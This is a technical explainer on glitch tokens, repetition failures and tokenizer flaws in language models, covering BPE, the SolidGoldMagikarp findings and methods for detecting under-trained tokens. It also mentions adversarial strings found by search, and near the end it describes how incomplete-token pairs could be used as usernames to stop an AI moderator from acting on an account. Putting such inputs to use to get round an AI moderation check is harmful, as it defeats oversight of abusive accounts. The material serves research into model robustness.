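# Anomalous inputs that derail language models: glitch tokens, repetition, adversarial strings and attention sinks

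## How does a language model read text, and what counts as an anomalous input?

An anomalous input is a short or harmless-looking piece of text that reliably makes a language model produce bizarre, irrelevant or endless output. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which has this effect on some GPT models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a plainer example, in which a model describes an icon library when the user writes "fort awesome" but a fort-building game when the user writes "fortawesome". Repetition can have a similar effect. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines why models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 drift into unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat a single word. Tang and colleagues list GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the newer models with similar problems.

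Most of the causes lie in steps that users never see, starting with the way software cuts text into pieces.

### From text to tokens

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers, not letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, symbols or bytes) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994 that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to text. BPE starts with single characters, counts every pair of adjacent tokens in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

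Sennrich and colleagues supply a toy text that is small enough to work through by hand: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. It has ten different letters, so the vocabulary starts with ten tokens. Without the end-of-word marker that their program adds, and taking the earlier pair when two counts tie, the first seven merges are:

| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
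|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest |

The vocabulary now has 17 tokens. The words "low" and "newest" are single tokens, "lower" is low + e + r, and "widest" is w + i + d + est. But "es", "lo", "ne" and "new" no longer occur as tokens in the text. BPE merged them into longer tokens but does not delete the shorter ones, so all four stay in the vocabulary.

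To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. "Lowest", which is not in the toy text, becomes low + est, both common tokens. "News" becomes new + s, and neither of those tokens would have appeared in the training data of a model trained only on the toy text.

Sennrich and colleagues noticed this in 2015. In a footnote they mention the piece "safeguar", which BPE had merged into "safeguard" every time. They found no such pieces when they tested their system, and suggested undoing merges if one turned up. Vocabularies have grown a lot since then. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts the leftovers in six current tokenizers, using the share of a token's occurrences in which it stands alone and not inside a longer token. In the toy text that share is 7 out of 7 for "low", 3 out of 9 for "est" and 0 out of 9 for "es". Real examples of leftovers include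 "_includ", "_delet" and "_tremend", where the underscore stands for a space. Sun and colleagues estimate that leftovers make up roughly 4% to 10% of English tokens, excluding useful pieces such as prefixes, which combine with many different neighbours. The exact figure depends on their cut-offs and on the public web collection they use in place of undisclosed training data. A leftover is not always faulty, since typos and odd punctuation occasionally bring some of them back.

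A token can also go unused because developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, using a smaller dataset, as Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp*. A string can be frequent enough in the tokenizer's data to get its own token but hardly appear in the model's training text.

### From tokens to predictions

The model first looks up each token number in a table. The matching row is a list of learned numbers called the token's embedding. The smallest version of GPT-2, which *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) rebuilds from random weights, has 50,257 tokens with 768 numbers each. Its table therefore holds about 38.6 million numbers, almost a third of the whole model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 201,088 tokens with 2,880 numbers each for two more recent models.

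The rows start out random and training adjusts them. Some models use one table for both reading and predicting ("tied" embeddings), while others use two. Land and Bartolo explain that with two tables, a training step does not change the input row of a token that is absent from the text in that step, apart from a general shrinking of weights that some developers apply. The input row of a token that never appears in training therefore keeps its random starting values or ends up close to zero.

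The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the small GPT-2 and 36 in gpt-oss-120b. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, the transformer, for translation. A token position's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the hidden state rather than replacing it.

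For attention, the model multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices and gets a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of position $i$ meets the keys of all positions up to $i$, and the result determines how much of each value flows into position $i$:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

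Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The softmax function turns scores into weights. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1, so standard attention cannot give zero weight everywhere, even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The small GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer.

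The sums in the formula stop at $i$ because causal masking prevents each position from using later ones. A model learns by predicting the next token, and if it had access to later tokens, it could just copy the answer. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, write the mask as minus infinity added to the score of every later position, which the exponential turns into a weight of zero. The first position can therefore give weight only to itself, so its hidden state never depends on the rest of the text, while every later position can use it. In many models, the first position holds a beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start and carries no text.

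The attention formula itself does not account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent pattern to each embedding. Llama 2 and many other recent models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position.

The feed-forward part consists of thousands of units called neurons. In the original design, each neuron computes a number from the hidden state, sets it to zero if it is negative, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the hidden state. Newer designs also multiply the number by a second one that acts as a gate. According to Tarasov and colleagues, these layers hold about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters. A single neuron with a large output can change a hidden state drastically.

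Because every part adds to the hidden state, its values would grow from layer to layer and upset the next computation. Normalisation layers rescale the vector before each part reads it. Llama 2 and Mistral use a simple form, for which *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) gives the formula:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2}}\odot\gamma$$

In this formula, $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state, and $\gamma$ is a learned multiplier for each entry. Leaving $\gamma$ aside, the vector (100, 1, 1, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). The output has the same norm (length) whatever the input, and a single huge entry shrinks all the others towards zero.

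After the last layer, the model compares the final position's hidden state with the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary to get one score per token. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output each time. Most chat products instead sample a token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the chosen token is added to the input and the model runs again, so one odd token becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

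### Chat templates

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Software inserts hidden markers that show where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. The pattern of markers is called the chat template. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* notes that formats differ even between chat models built on the same base model.

The gpt-oss models, for example, use special tokens to mark message boundaries and keywords to identify each message's author. OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly without this format. They are also trained to rank system instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. The network has no separate channel for each speaker, so the model's ability to tell the user's words from its own depends on how well it learned in training what the markers mean.

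### Which inputs are anomalous?

A workable definition of an anomalous input has three conditions. First, a person would find the input easy or dismiss it as harmless noise. Second, the model fails on it reliably. For a given prompt, one run can show this under greedy decoding, but sampling requires many runs. Third, the failure is out of proportion to the input, as when a model asked to repeat one word ends up producing a page of unrelated text.

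Inputs that only make a model miscount letters fall just outside the definition of an anomalous input. If "newest" is a single token, the input doesn't spell out its six letters, so the model has to have learned the spelling from other text. A wrong count is a small, understandable error, and the rest of the reply usually makes sense. Tang and colleagues use a broader definition. They test whether a model can repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and they classify any token that fails at least one test as a glitch token. About 17% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's vocabulary meets this definition, which is probably far more tokens than would derail a conversation. Dropping the counting test did not change which repair methods worked best, so the choice of definition affects the number of glitch tokens more than the comparison of repair methods.

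Blocked names are harder to classify as anomalous inputs. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names that had the same effect, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. From the user's side, these names meet all three conditions, because they are harmless and the failure came every time and ended the whole chat. But the names caused no trouble through OpenAI's programming interface, and Ars Technica traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter that stopped the output before it reached the user. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. A commenter in the forum thread *why does chatgpt throw an error when outputting david mayer* had also argued against a glitch token, because most tokenizers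 would split the name in two and it is common on the web. The definition therefore needs a fourth condition, that the fault lies in the model or in the way text reaches it, not in a filter added afterwards. Running the same prompt through the programming interface is a quick but imperfect way to check this.

Ordinary persuasion and misinformation are not anomalous inputs either. If a prompt contains a false statistic and the model repeats it, the output follows from what the prompt means, and a human reader might well make the same mistake. Rewording the input helps to tell the cases apart, because a misleading argument usually still misleads in other words, whereas "fortawesome" loses its effect with one added space. Some attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules fall between the two categories, and this test will not classify all of them.

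How people find an anomalous input also matters. Some turn up by accident, in ordinary use or while someone is browsing a vocabulary, and these can affect users who mean no harm. Others come from an automatic search that swaps tokens and keeps the changes that push the model towards a chosen output. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. A successful search proves that a weakness exists somewhere among them, but it is little evidence of how often anyone would encounter it by chance. The two origins can also mix, as when Yona and colleagues started from the accidental repeated-word failure and then constructed inputs without exact repetition that triggered the same mechanism.

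Five kinds of input meet the definition:

- glitch tokens, which make a model fail at tasks as simple as repeating them
- long runs of one repeated word, after which the model drifts into unrelated text
- prompts that end in a repetition loop, where the model keeps producing the same word or passage and cannot stop
- adversarial strings, often nonsense to a reader, that a search program has tuned to push the model towards a chosen behaviour
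- punctuation that makes a model misread whose turn it is, as in a 2026 case with Claude Opus 5

The repeated-word failure also involves attention sinks, positions that receive very large attention weights whatever they contain. These sinks are normal in most transformers and usually harmless.

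## What are glitch tokens, and where do they come from?

Most of the known glitch tokens are scraps of web pages, usernames or program code. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found them by accident while working on a different problem, and published the first detailed account in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*.

### The discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins wanted a program that could find the prompt most likely to make a model write a given word. Researchers do something similar with image classifiers by starting from random pixels and adjusting them in small steps to maximize the classifier's score for a label such as "goldfish". This is harder with text because tokens can't be adjusted in small steps. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore adjusted embeddings, which can take any value, and kept pulling them back towards the embeddings of real tokens.

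This works only if tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings. To check, they sorted GPT-2's 50,257 tokens into clusters and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre, or centroid. The same few strings turned up whatever the cluster was about, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (the leading space is part of the token). They had expected a typical member of each cluster, but most of the time the string did not even belong to it.

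Many of these tokens were very close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. The researchers had first guessed that the tokens had the smallest norms, but this was wrong. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 away from the centroid, while the average token is 1.003 away. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the members of a cluster are all fairly far from its centre, so a point near the centroid of the whole vocabulary can be closer to the cluster's centre than any of its members. A reader of the follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), recognised this as hubness, a known effect in which a few points become the nearest neighbours of many others.

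Web searches turned up little about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT. Over many attempts, it read " SolidGoldMagikarp" back as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". The wrong answer depended on the model. According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a social media thread from three days before the post, the GPT-3 version text-davinci-002 reliably answered "disperse" where ChatGPT answered "distribute". One participant used such differences to match chat models with their base models.

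For systematic tests, Rumbelow and Watkins turned to davinci-instruct-beta, an early GPT-3 version trained to follow instructions. They put the tokens into twelve slightly different requests to repeat a string. The replies included:

| Kind of reply | Token in the request | GPT-3's output |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | several | "I can't hear you." |
| Wrong word | " guiIcon" | "idiosyncrasy" |
| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
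| Wrong spelling | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |

Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of several thousand replies contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the models repeat without trouble. They could not find out why because OpenAI had not published GPT-3's embeddings.

The replies also varied when they should not have. At temperature 0, OpenAI's setting for greedy decoding, one request containing " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that rounding errors are responsible. Computers round the numbers they store, and the errors can differ slightly between runs. This normally makes no difference, because the most likely token is well ahead of the next. If a glitch token leaves several candidates almost level, a tiny error can determine which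 one the model picks, and the rest of the reply changes too.

They then ran all 50,257 tokens through GPT-3 and checked the few thousand failures again with ChatGPT, which left 374 tokens. They classed 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly word endings. ChatGPT repeats "bsite" as "website", "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics", but can write the fragment if the request is phrased differently. The embeddings of these tokens evidently carry useful information, because the model completes each fragment to the right word. The boundary between the groups is a matter of judgement, as the two researchers say.

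GPT-2 and GPT-J have no training in following instructions, so a request to repeat a string tells little about them. Rumbelow and Watkins instead gave them three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a fourth string to copy. They tried 85 glitch tokens, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits:

| Model | Glitch tokens copied | Words copied | Nonsense copied |
|---|---|---|---|
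| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The nonsense strings show that the copying errors come from the token rather than the strangeness of the text. They are at least as strange to a reader as "EStreamFrame", but the tokenizer splits them into short, common pieces, which the models copy well.

### Where the strings came from

Several glitch tokens are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" are the names of two prolific members. BPE merges frequent strings into tokens whether or not they mean anything, and a name that appears next to tens of thousands of posts is frequent.

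Another of these names caused errors in GPT-4, a later model. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (June 2023), Willison reported that GPT-4 treated the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string probably comes from the user davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts in r/counting. Willison gives the token's number as 23282, which is its number in GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-4 has a newer and larger vocabulary, so the number does not prove that " davidjl" is a single token there too, but the errors are what one would expect if it is. The wrong answers contain some of the right letters, which suggests that the model had seen the token a few times.

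Games are another large source. " attRot" is a variable in Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight simulator. " Leilan" and " Skydragon" are characters in the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) recounts direct evidence for the Puzzle & Dragons tokens. About a fifth of the text behind GPT-2's vocabulary is public, and a reader who searched it found garbled text dumps from the game, apparently log files. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that tokens such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" came from the inner workings of shopping websites.

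The token numbers also reflect some of this history, because GPT-2 numbers its tokens in the order BPE created them. "oreAndOnline" is 40240, "InstoreAndOnline" is 40241 and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" is 40242. BPE made them one after another, as it did "ne", "new" and "newest" in the toy text, so the two shorter strings probably rarely occurred outside the longest one. Rumbelow and Watkins found more than a dozen such nested families. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat a long member of a family, it sometimes stopped where a shorter glitch token began.

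*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) turns this kind of inference into a statistical test of whether a tokenizer's builders used a particular dataset. The test measures what share of the dataset's text falls on rare tokens and compares the result across tokenizers built by the same procedure. Common tokens such as "the" or "house" provide little evidence because they would enter the vocabulary whatever the data. Deleting the rare tokens weakens the evidence but can still leave traces in how the remaining tokenizer splits the text.

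### Why a token can be missing from the training text

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a "possible, partial explanation" that later work has largely borne out. In steps:

1. Developers run BPE on a collection of text, and any string that occurs often enough gets a token.
2. They fix the vocabulary. The model's tables will have one row per token, so changing it later is awkward.
3. They assemble the model's training text separately and filter it more strictly. Log files, spam and endless lists of numbers are natural things to remove.
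4. During training, the token for a removed string hardly ever comes up, so its embedding gets few useful updates or none.
5. A user types the string. The tokenizer still turns it into that one token, and the model looks up a row that training has barely touched.

Land and Bartolo tested this explanation on many models by picking out suspicious tokens and checking whether the model could repeat them. EleutherAI built GPT-NeoX's tokenizer on the same text it used to train the model, and only 10 of the 993 suspicious tokens tested were under-trained. For GPT-J, EleutherAI used similar training text but reused GPT-2's vocabulary, and 200 of 999 tested tokens were under-trained. GPT-2 XL itself had 67 of 999. All three vocabularies have about 50,000 entries.

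GPT-J and GPT-NeoX make the fairest comparison because both use separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, whereas GPT-2 uses one table for both. The two models differ in size and other details, but the twentyfold gap between them is hard to explain without the borrowed vocabulary. The gap between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL is weaker evidence, since part of it may come from the difference in tables.

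A mismatch between datasets is the main cause of under-trained tokens, but there are others. These tokens fall into roughly five overlapping types.

**Leftover merge fragments**, like "new" in the toy text, can arise even if the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same data. Examples include "GoldMagikarp" and the mostly harmless "ysics".

**Strings from a single document** can become tokens because BPE counts every occurrence of a string, so one file that repeats it ten thousand times counts as much as ten thousand files that contain it once. Land and Bartolo traced odd tokens in StarCoder2, a model for program code, to individual files containing "lorem ipsum" filler text, base-64 data (binary data written as text) and material for the word game Wordle.

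**Partial characters** come from tokenizers that work on bytes. UTF-8, the usual text encoding, uses one byte for an English letter and two to four for most other characters. A byte-level vocabulary starts with all 256 possible byte values, but valid UTF-8 never uses 13 of them. In GPT-J, the 50 tokens nearest to the centroid include 13 single bytes with no printable form, and their values match exactly the 13 that UTF-8 never uses. Correctly encoded training text cannot contain these tokens. They lie in the same small region as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is good evidence that it too was almost or entirely absent from the training data.

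**Unreachable tokens** are in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer never produces them from text. Most tokenizers first split text by fixed rules, for instance between a word and the punctuation after it, and then form tokens only within each piece. If a token spans a place where the rules always split, no input can produce it. Researchers can find these tokens by decoding each token to text, encoding that text again and checking whether the same token comes back. Users can't produce an unreachable token by typing, so it mostly wastes a row in the embedding table.

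**Manually added tokens** include markers that developers reserve for later use and padding that brings the vocabulary to a convenient size. GPT-J has 143 dummy tokens that pad its vocabulary from 50,257 to 50,400.

*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) adds encoding errors and inconsistent preprocessing to the list of causes. It notes that developers still rarely identify under-trained tokens, and that a flaw in the vocabulary persists through training and deployment.

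### What training does to an unseen token

An unseen token's row in the input table and its row in the output table change in quite different ways. The input row changes only through weight decay, the general shrinking of weights that some developers apply at every step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the input embedding $e_v$ of an unseen token $v$ after $T$ steps is

$$e_v^{(T)}=(1-\eta\lambda)^T\,e_v^{(0)}$$

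With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, about 5% of the starting value is left after 100,000 steps.

The distances in GPT-J are consistent with such shrinking. The 28 tokens nearest to the centroid are all between 0.062 and 0.065 away from it. If their rows have shrunk to almost nothing, they are all close to zero and therefore nearly the same distance from the centroid. But rows that started with very small random values would give similar distances, so the distances alone don't show whether the rows shrank.

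The output table behaves differently because every token in the vocabulary gets a score at every position. Let $h$ be the final hidden state, $u_v$ the output embedding of token $v$, and $p_v$ the probability that the model gives it. When some other token is the correct answer, plain gradient descent on the usual training loss makes the update

$$u_v\leftarrow u_v-\eta\,p_v\,h$$

The step lowers $v$'s score for that hidden state by $\eta\,p_v\,\lVert h\rVert^2$. Training also raises a normal token's score whenever that token is the correct answer. An unseen token is never the correct answer, so training keeps lowering its score until $p_v$ is close to zero and the updates become tiny. This makes the token very hard for the model to write, even when a user explicitly asks for it. Training also moves the output embeddings of all unseen tokens away from the same hidden states, so these embeddings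 become similar to one another, and detection methods use this similarity.

Some models, including GPT-2, use one embedding table for both input and output. A token that never appears in the training input gets no signal from the input side, so output training mostly determines where its row ends up. Closeness to the centroid is not a reliable sign of a glitch token. Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens among the tokens closest to the centroid in GPT-2 small but among the farthest in GPT-2 XL, at a distance of about 3.3 compared with an average of 1.8. They suggested that the embeddings had stayed near their starting values, which differed between the two models. This can't fully explain where the glitch tokens are, because output training moves the rows in a shared table.

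A shared table may also make copying easier. A reader of the post suggested that GPT-J's separate tables were one reason for its poor score in the copying test, 20% against 51% for the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Presumably, a model with two tables has to learn which output row belongs to which input row, and it gets no examples for an unseen token. With one table the two rows are identical, so information about the input token already points towards the right output. This would explain GPT-2 XL's score, but GPT-2 small also has one table and scored only 21%.

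### From a bad embedding to a bad answer

The normalisation layers may explain why a row of almost zeros can disturb the model instead of acting like a missing token. The explanation below is inferred from how these layers work, not from experiments.

RMSNorm divides a vector by the typical size of its entries. The ordinary vector (3, −1, 2, 1) becomes about (1.55, −0.52, 1.03, 0.52). A vector a hundred times smaller, (0.03, −0.01, 0.02, 0.01), becomes almost exactly the same vector. Shrinking an embedding therefore does not make the first layer's input smaller. Any direction left over from the random initialization is scaled up to normal size, and the layer processes it like the direction of any other word. Programs add a tiny constant before dividing, to avoid division by zero, so an embedding extremely close to zero stays small.

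Small embedding rows cause a second problem. Each layer adds its results to the hidden state, and normalisation keeps those results from shrinking with the embedding. After one layer, the position may hold mostly information that attention brought in from the rest of the sentence, and little about the token itself. That would fit some of GPT-3's stranger evasions, such as "You said 'string'", where the model seems to replace the missing token with wording from the request.

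In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and labelled the 6,425 it failed to repeat as glitch tokens. For these and an equal number of normal tokens, they recorded attention weights and feed-forward values in every layer on the model's first pass, before it had written anything. The attention weights for normal tokens followed a fairly smooth distribution, mostly at low values, while those for glitch tokens were more erratic. In the feed-forward layers, the values for normal tokens formed a dense cluster, while those for glitch tokens were widely scattered.

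The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31, the later part of the network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small disturbance at the start grows as it passes through the model. They found similar patterns in Qwen-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In Qwen, attention weights were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens but concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. With glitch tokens, then, most of the attention went to one position instead of being spread over several.

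These measurements show that glitch tokens disturb the whole computation and not only the last step, but they are weaker evidence that the disturbance grows through the layers. Zhang and colleagues sorted the tokens by whether the model answered correctly, and the answer takes shape in the later layers, so some difference would appear there whatever the cause. Their test also labels a fifth of the vocabulary as glitch tokens, and many of those are probably word fragments that the model handles well enough in normal text. Comparing tokens by how often they occurred in training would be more conclusive.

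### Cases that are harder to explain

#### " petertodd"

The glitch token " petertodd" had effects related to the string's meaning, which would not be expected if the token were simply unseen in training. The string is the online name of a Bitcoin developer, and in GPT-3 it triggered unusually dark output. When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat it "immediately!", the model spelled out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. Questions about the string often produced answers about tyrants, antagonists or nihilists, and poems about it were mostly bleak. Some replies had cryptocurrency themes, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Watkins argues that machine learning theory might explain why the token causes erratic behaviour, but not why it causes this particular kind.

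text-davinci-003 also replaced the token with other glitch tokens. Watkins asked it for a poem about " petertodd" 2,000 times. About 52% of the poems mentioned " Leilan", often as a moon goddess, and 24% mentioned " Skydragon". Only twelve mentioned " petertodd".

Under-training explains part of this. Training pushes down a rare token's output embedding in almost every context, so the model rarely writes " petertodd" and substitutes something else. The cryptocurrency themes suggest that the model had occasionally seen the token in training. A handful of examples could give an embedding some real associations without separating it cleanly from its neighbours. Another Bitcoin developer's username, " gmaxwell", also fits this partly trained category. When a reader of *SolidGoldMagikarp II* asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with " gmaxwell", it gave "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin". For "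 attRot", the variable from the spaceflight game, it answered with mythology.

The dark tone is harder to explain, and some of the more dramatic outputs may come more from the request than from the token. The same reader told the model that a list of glitch tokens was a coded language and asked how its creator would describe itself. The model described a powerful being that spreads its code across the universe. When the reader repeated the request without the glitch tokens, the model wrote, "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential". This result doesn't explain the " petertodd" poems, which came from much plainer requests, but it is a reason to run a control before reading meaning into such output.

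In February 2023 OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that it no longer malfunctioned on these tokens. When asked about " petertodd", it now wrote cheerful verse praising the Bitcoin developer. Watkins thinks this is most likely because ChatGPT now receives the name in three pieces, "pet", "erto" and "dd". If so, the model's training had already included the information, but the single token retrieved it poorly.

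#### "fortawesome"

The example from Tang and colleagues supports the same conclusion in a newer model, which correctly identifies "fort awesome" as an icon library but describes a fort-building game when the space is missing. "Fortawesome" is best known from the package names of that library, Font Awesome. The correct answer shows that the model has learned about the library. A completely untrained embedding could not have led the model to mention a fort, so the single token must have had some training. One plausible explanation is that the string appears mostly in lists of software packages, where predicting the next token takes little understanding of what the package does. Tang and colleagues warn that such tokens are easy to trigger by accident because they look so ordinary.

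Both cases suggest that tokens can be under-trained to different degrees. The 13 unused bytes, which no valid text contains, are at one extreme. Tokens at the other extreme have had just enough training for the model to give a plausible but wrong answer, which a user is less likely to notice than an insult.

#### Pairs of well-trained tokens

*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that doesn't require under-trained tokens. Byte-level BPE ignores the boundaries between characters, so some tokens begin or end partway through a character. Llama 3.1's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens includes 1,224 of these incomplete tokens, which can be fully decoded only next to a token that supplies the missing bytes.

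One example is the string "ट能", a Devanagari letter followed by a Chinese character. Each character takes three bytes. The tokenizer puts the first two bytes of the Devanagari letter into one token, and its last byte plus the whole Chinese character into another. Both tokens are common, but they normally appear next to other tokens, since few people write Hindi and Chinese within one word. When researchers asked Qwen2.5 what the string meant, it described a garbled symbol. When they split the string between the two characters instead, the model correctly identified the Devanagari consonant.

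To rule out ordinary glitch tokens, Jang and colleagues ranked each vocabulary by how well trained its tokens appeared to be and discarded the lower half. From the rest they built up to 100 pairs per model that mixed two writing systems. A pair counted as a failure only if the model could not reproduce it in any of four different requests. For comparison they used pairs of complete tokens with about the same rank, and they also tested the original strings again with a split at the character boundaries:

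| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens | Same text, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column matters most because it changes the tokens but keeps the text the same. The new split helps a great deal in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-Nemo, even though it gives the model more tokens to copy and a sequence that its tokenizer would never produce. This suggests that mixed writing systems alone don't explain these models' failures. EXAONE still fails half the time, so it must also have trouble with something else about these strings. Command-R does not improve at all. Jang and colleagues suggest that its vocabulary, about twice the size of the others, might play a role, but they could not isolate the cause.

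Their explanation is that a stray byte can belong to many unrelated characters, so the model learns to interpret an incomplete token from the few tokens that usually appear beside it. This fails when the neighbour is unfamiliar. A pair of tokens can therefore be under-trained even if each token is common. Llama 3.1's incomplete tokens alone allow about 71,000 valid pairs, and checking the vocabulary one token at a time would miss every failure among them. Jang and colleagues point out that someone could choose such a pair as a username to prevent an AI moderator from writing the name correctly and acting against the account.

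## How are glitch tokens found, and how many are there?

Rumbelow and Watkins tested every token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Some vocabularies are now five times as large, and every model needs its own test because two models with the same vocabulary can fail on different tokens. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts. Some use a model's weights to predict which tokens are under-trained, and others search for tokens the model fails on, whatever the cause. The resulting counts for Llama 2 7B range from 20 tokens to 6,425.

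### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo work in three stages, and the first needs only the tokenizer. They use the decoding check described above to find unreachable tokens, then set these aside along with tokens that hold only part of a character, because neither kind fits into an automatic test prompt. This stage alone revealed configuration errors. More than 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models were unreachable, and Google fixed a problem with HTML tags in Gemma's tokenizer after Land and Bartolo reported it.

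The second stage ranks the remaining tokens by how under-trained they look. If a model has separate input and output embedding tables, the indicator is the norm of the token's input embedding. The input embeddings of unseen tokens shrink or stay small, so a low norm suggests that a token is under-trained.

This doesn't work for models that use one table for both purposes. For those, Land and Bartolo rely on the fact that training pushes the output embeddings of all unseen tokens in a similar direction. They take a set $R$ of tokens that are certainly unused, such as padding rows, and average their output embeddings. They then measure the cosine distance between this average and the output embedding $u_v$ of each token $v$:

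$$u_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}u_i,\qquad \delta_v=1-\frac{u_v\cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_v\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

A distance of 0 means the two vectors point the same way, 1 means they are at right angles, and 2 means they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect the distance.

In the third stage, Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts that would make almost any model repeat a token if it were normal. The first is a log of a device that repeats its input, with the candidate token in every entry. The second asks an assistant what the token means, after an example in which the answer begins by quoting the string it was asked about. The third is the token several times in a row. The model writes three tokens after each prompt, and Land and Bartolo record the highest probability it gives the candidate at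 any of the three positions. They confirm the token as under-trained if this probability is below 1% for all three prompts.

For example, an invented model has embeddings of two numbers each. Two unused tokens have the output embeddings (1, −2) and (3, −2), so $u_{\text{ref}}$ is (2, −2). For a token X with embedding (4, −3), the dot product is 14 and the norms are 5 and 2.83, which gives a distance of 1 − 14/14.14 = 0.01.

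| Token | Output embedding | Distance | Highest probability in each prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (4, −3) | 0.01 | 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.2% | confirmed |
| Y | (2, 0) | 0.29 | 0.2%, 0.4%, 62% | not confirmed |
| Z | (1, 3) | 1.45 | no test | not a candidate |

Token Y fails badly on two prompts, but one success is enough for the test not to count it as a glitch token. The test is deliberately strict, so it misses some tokens that cause problems in ordinary use.

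#### How well the shortcut works

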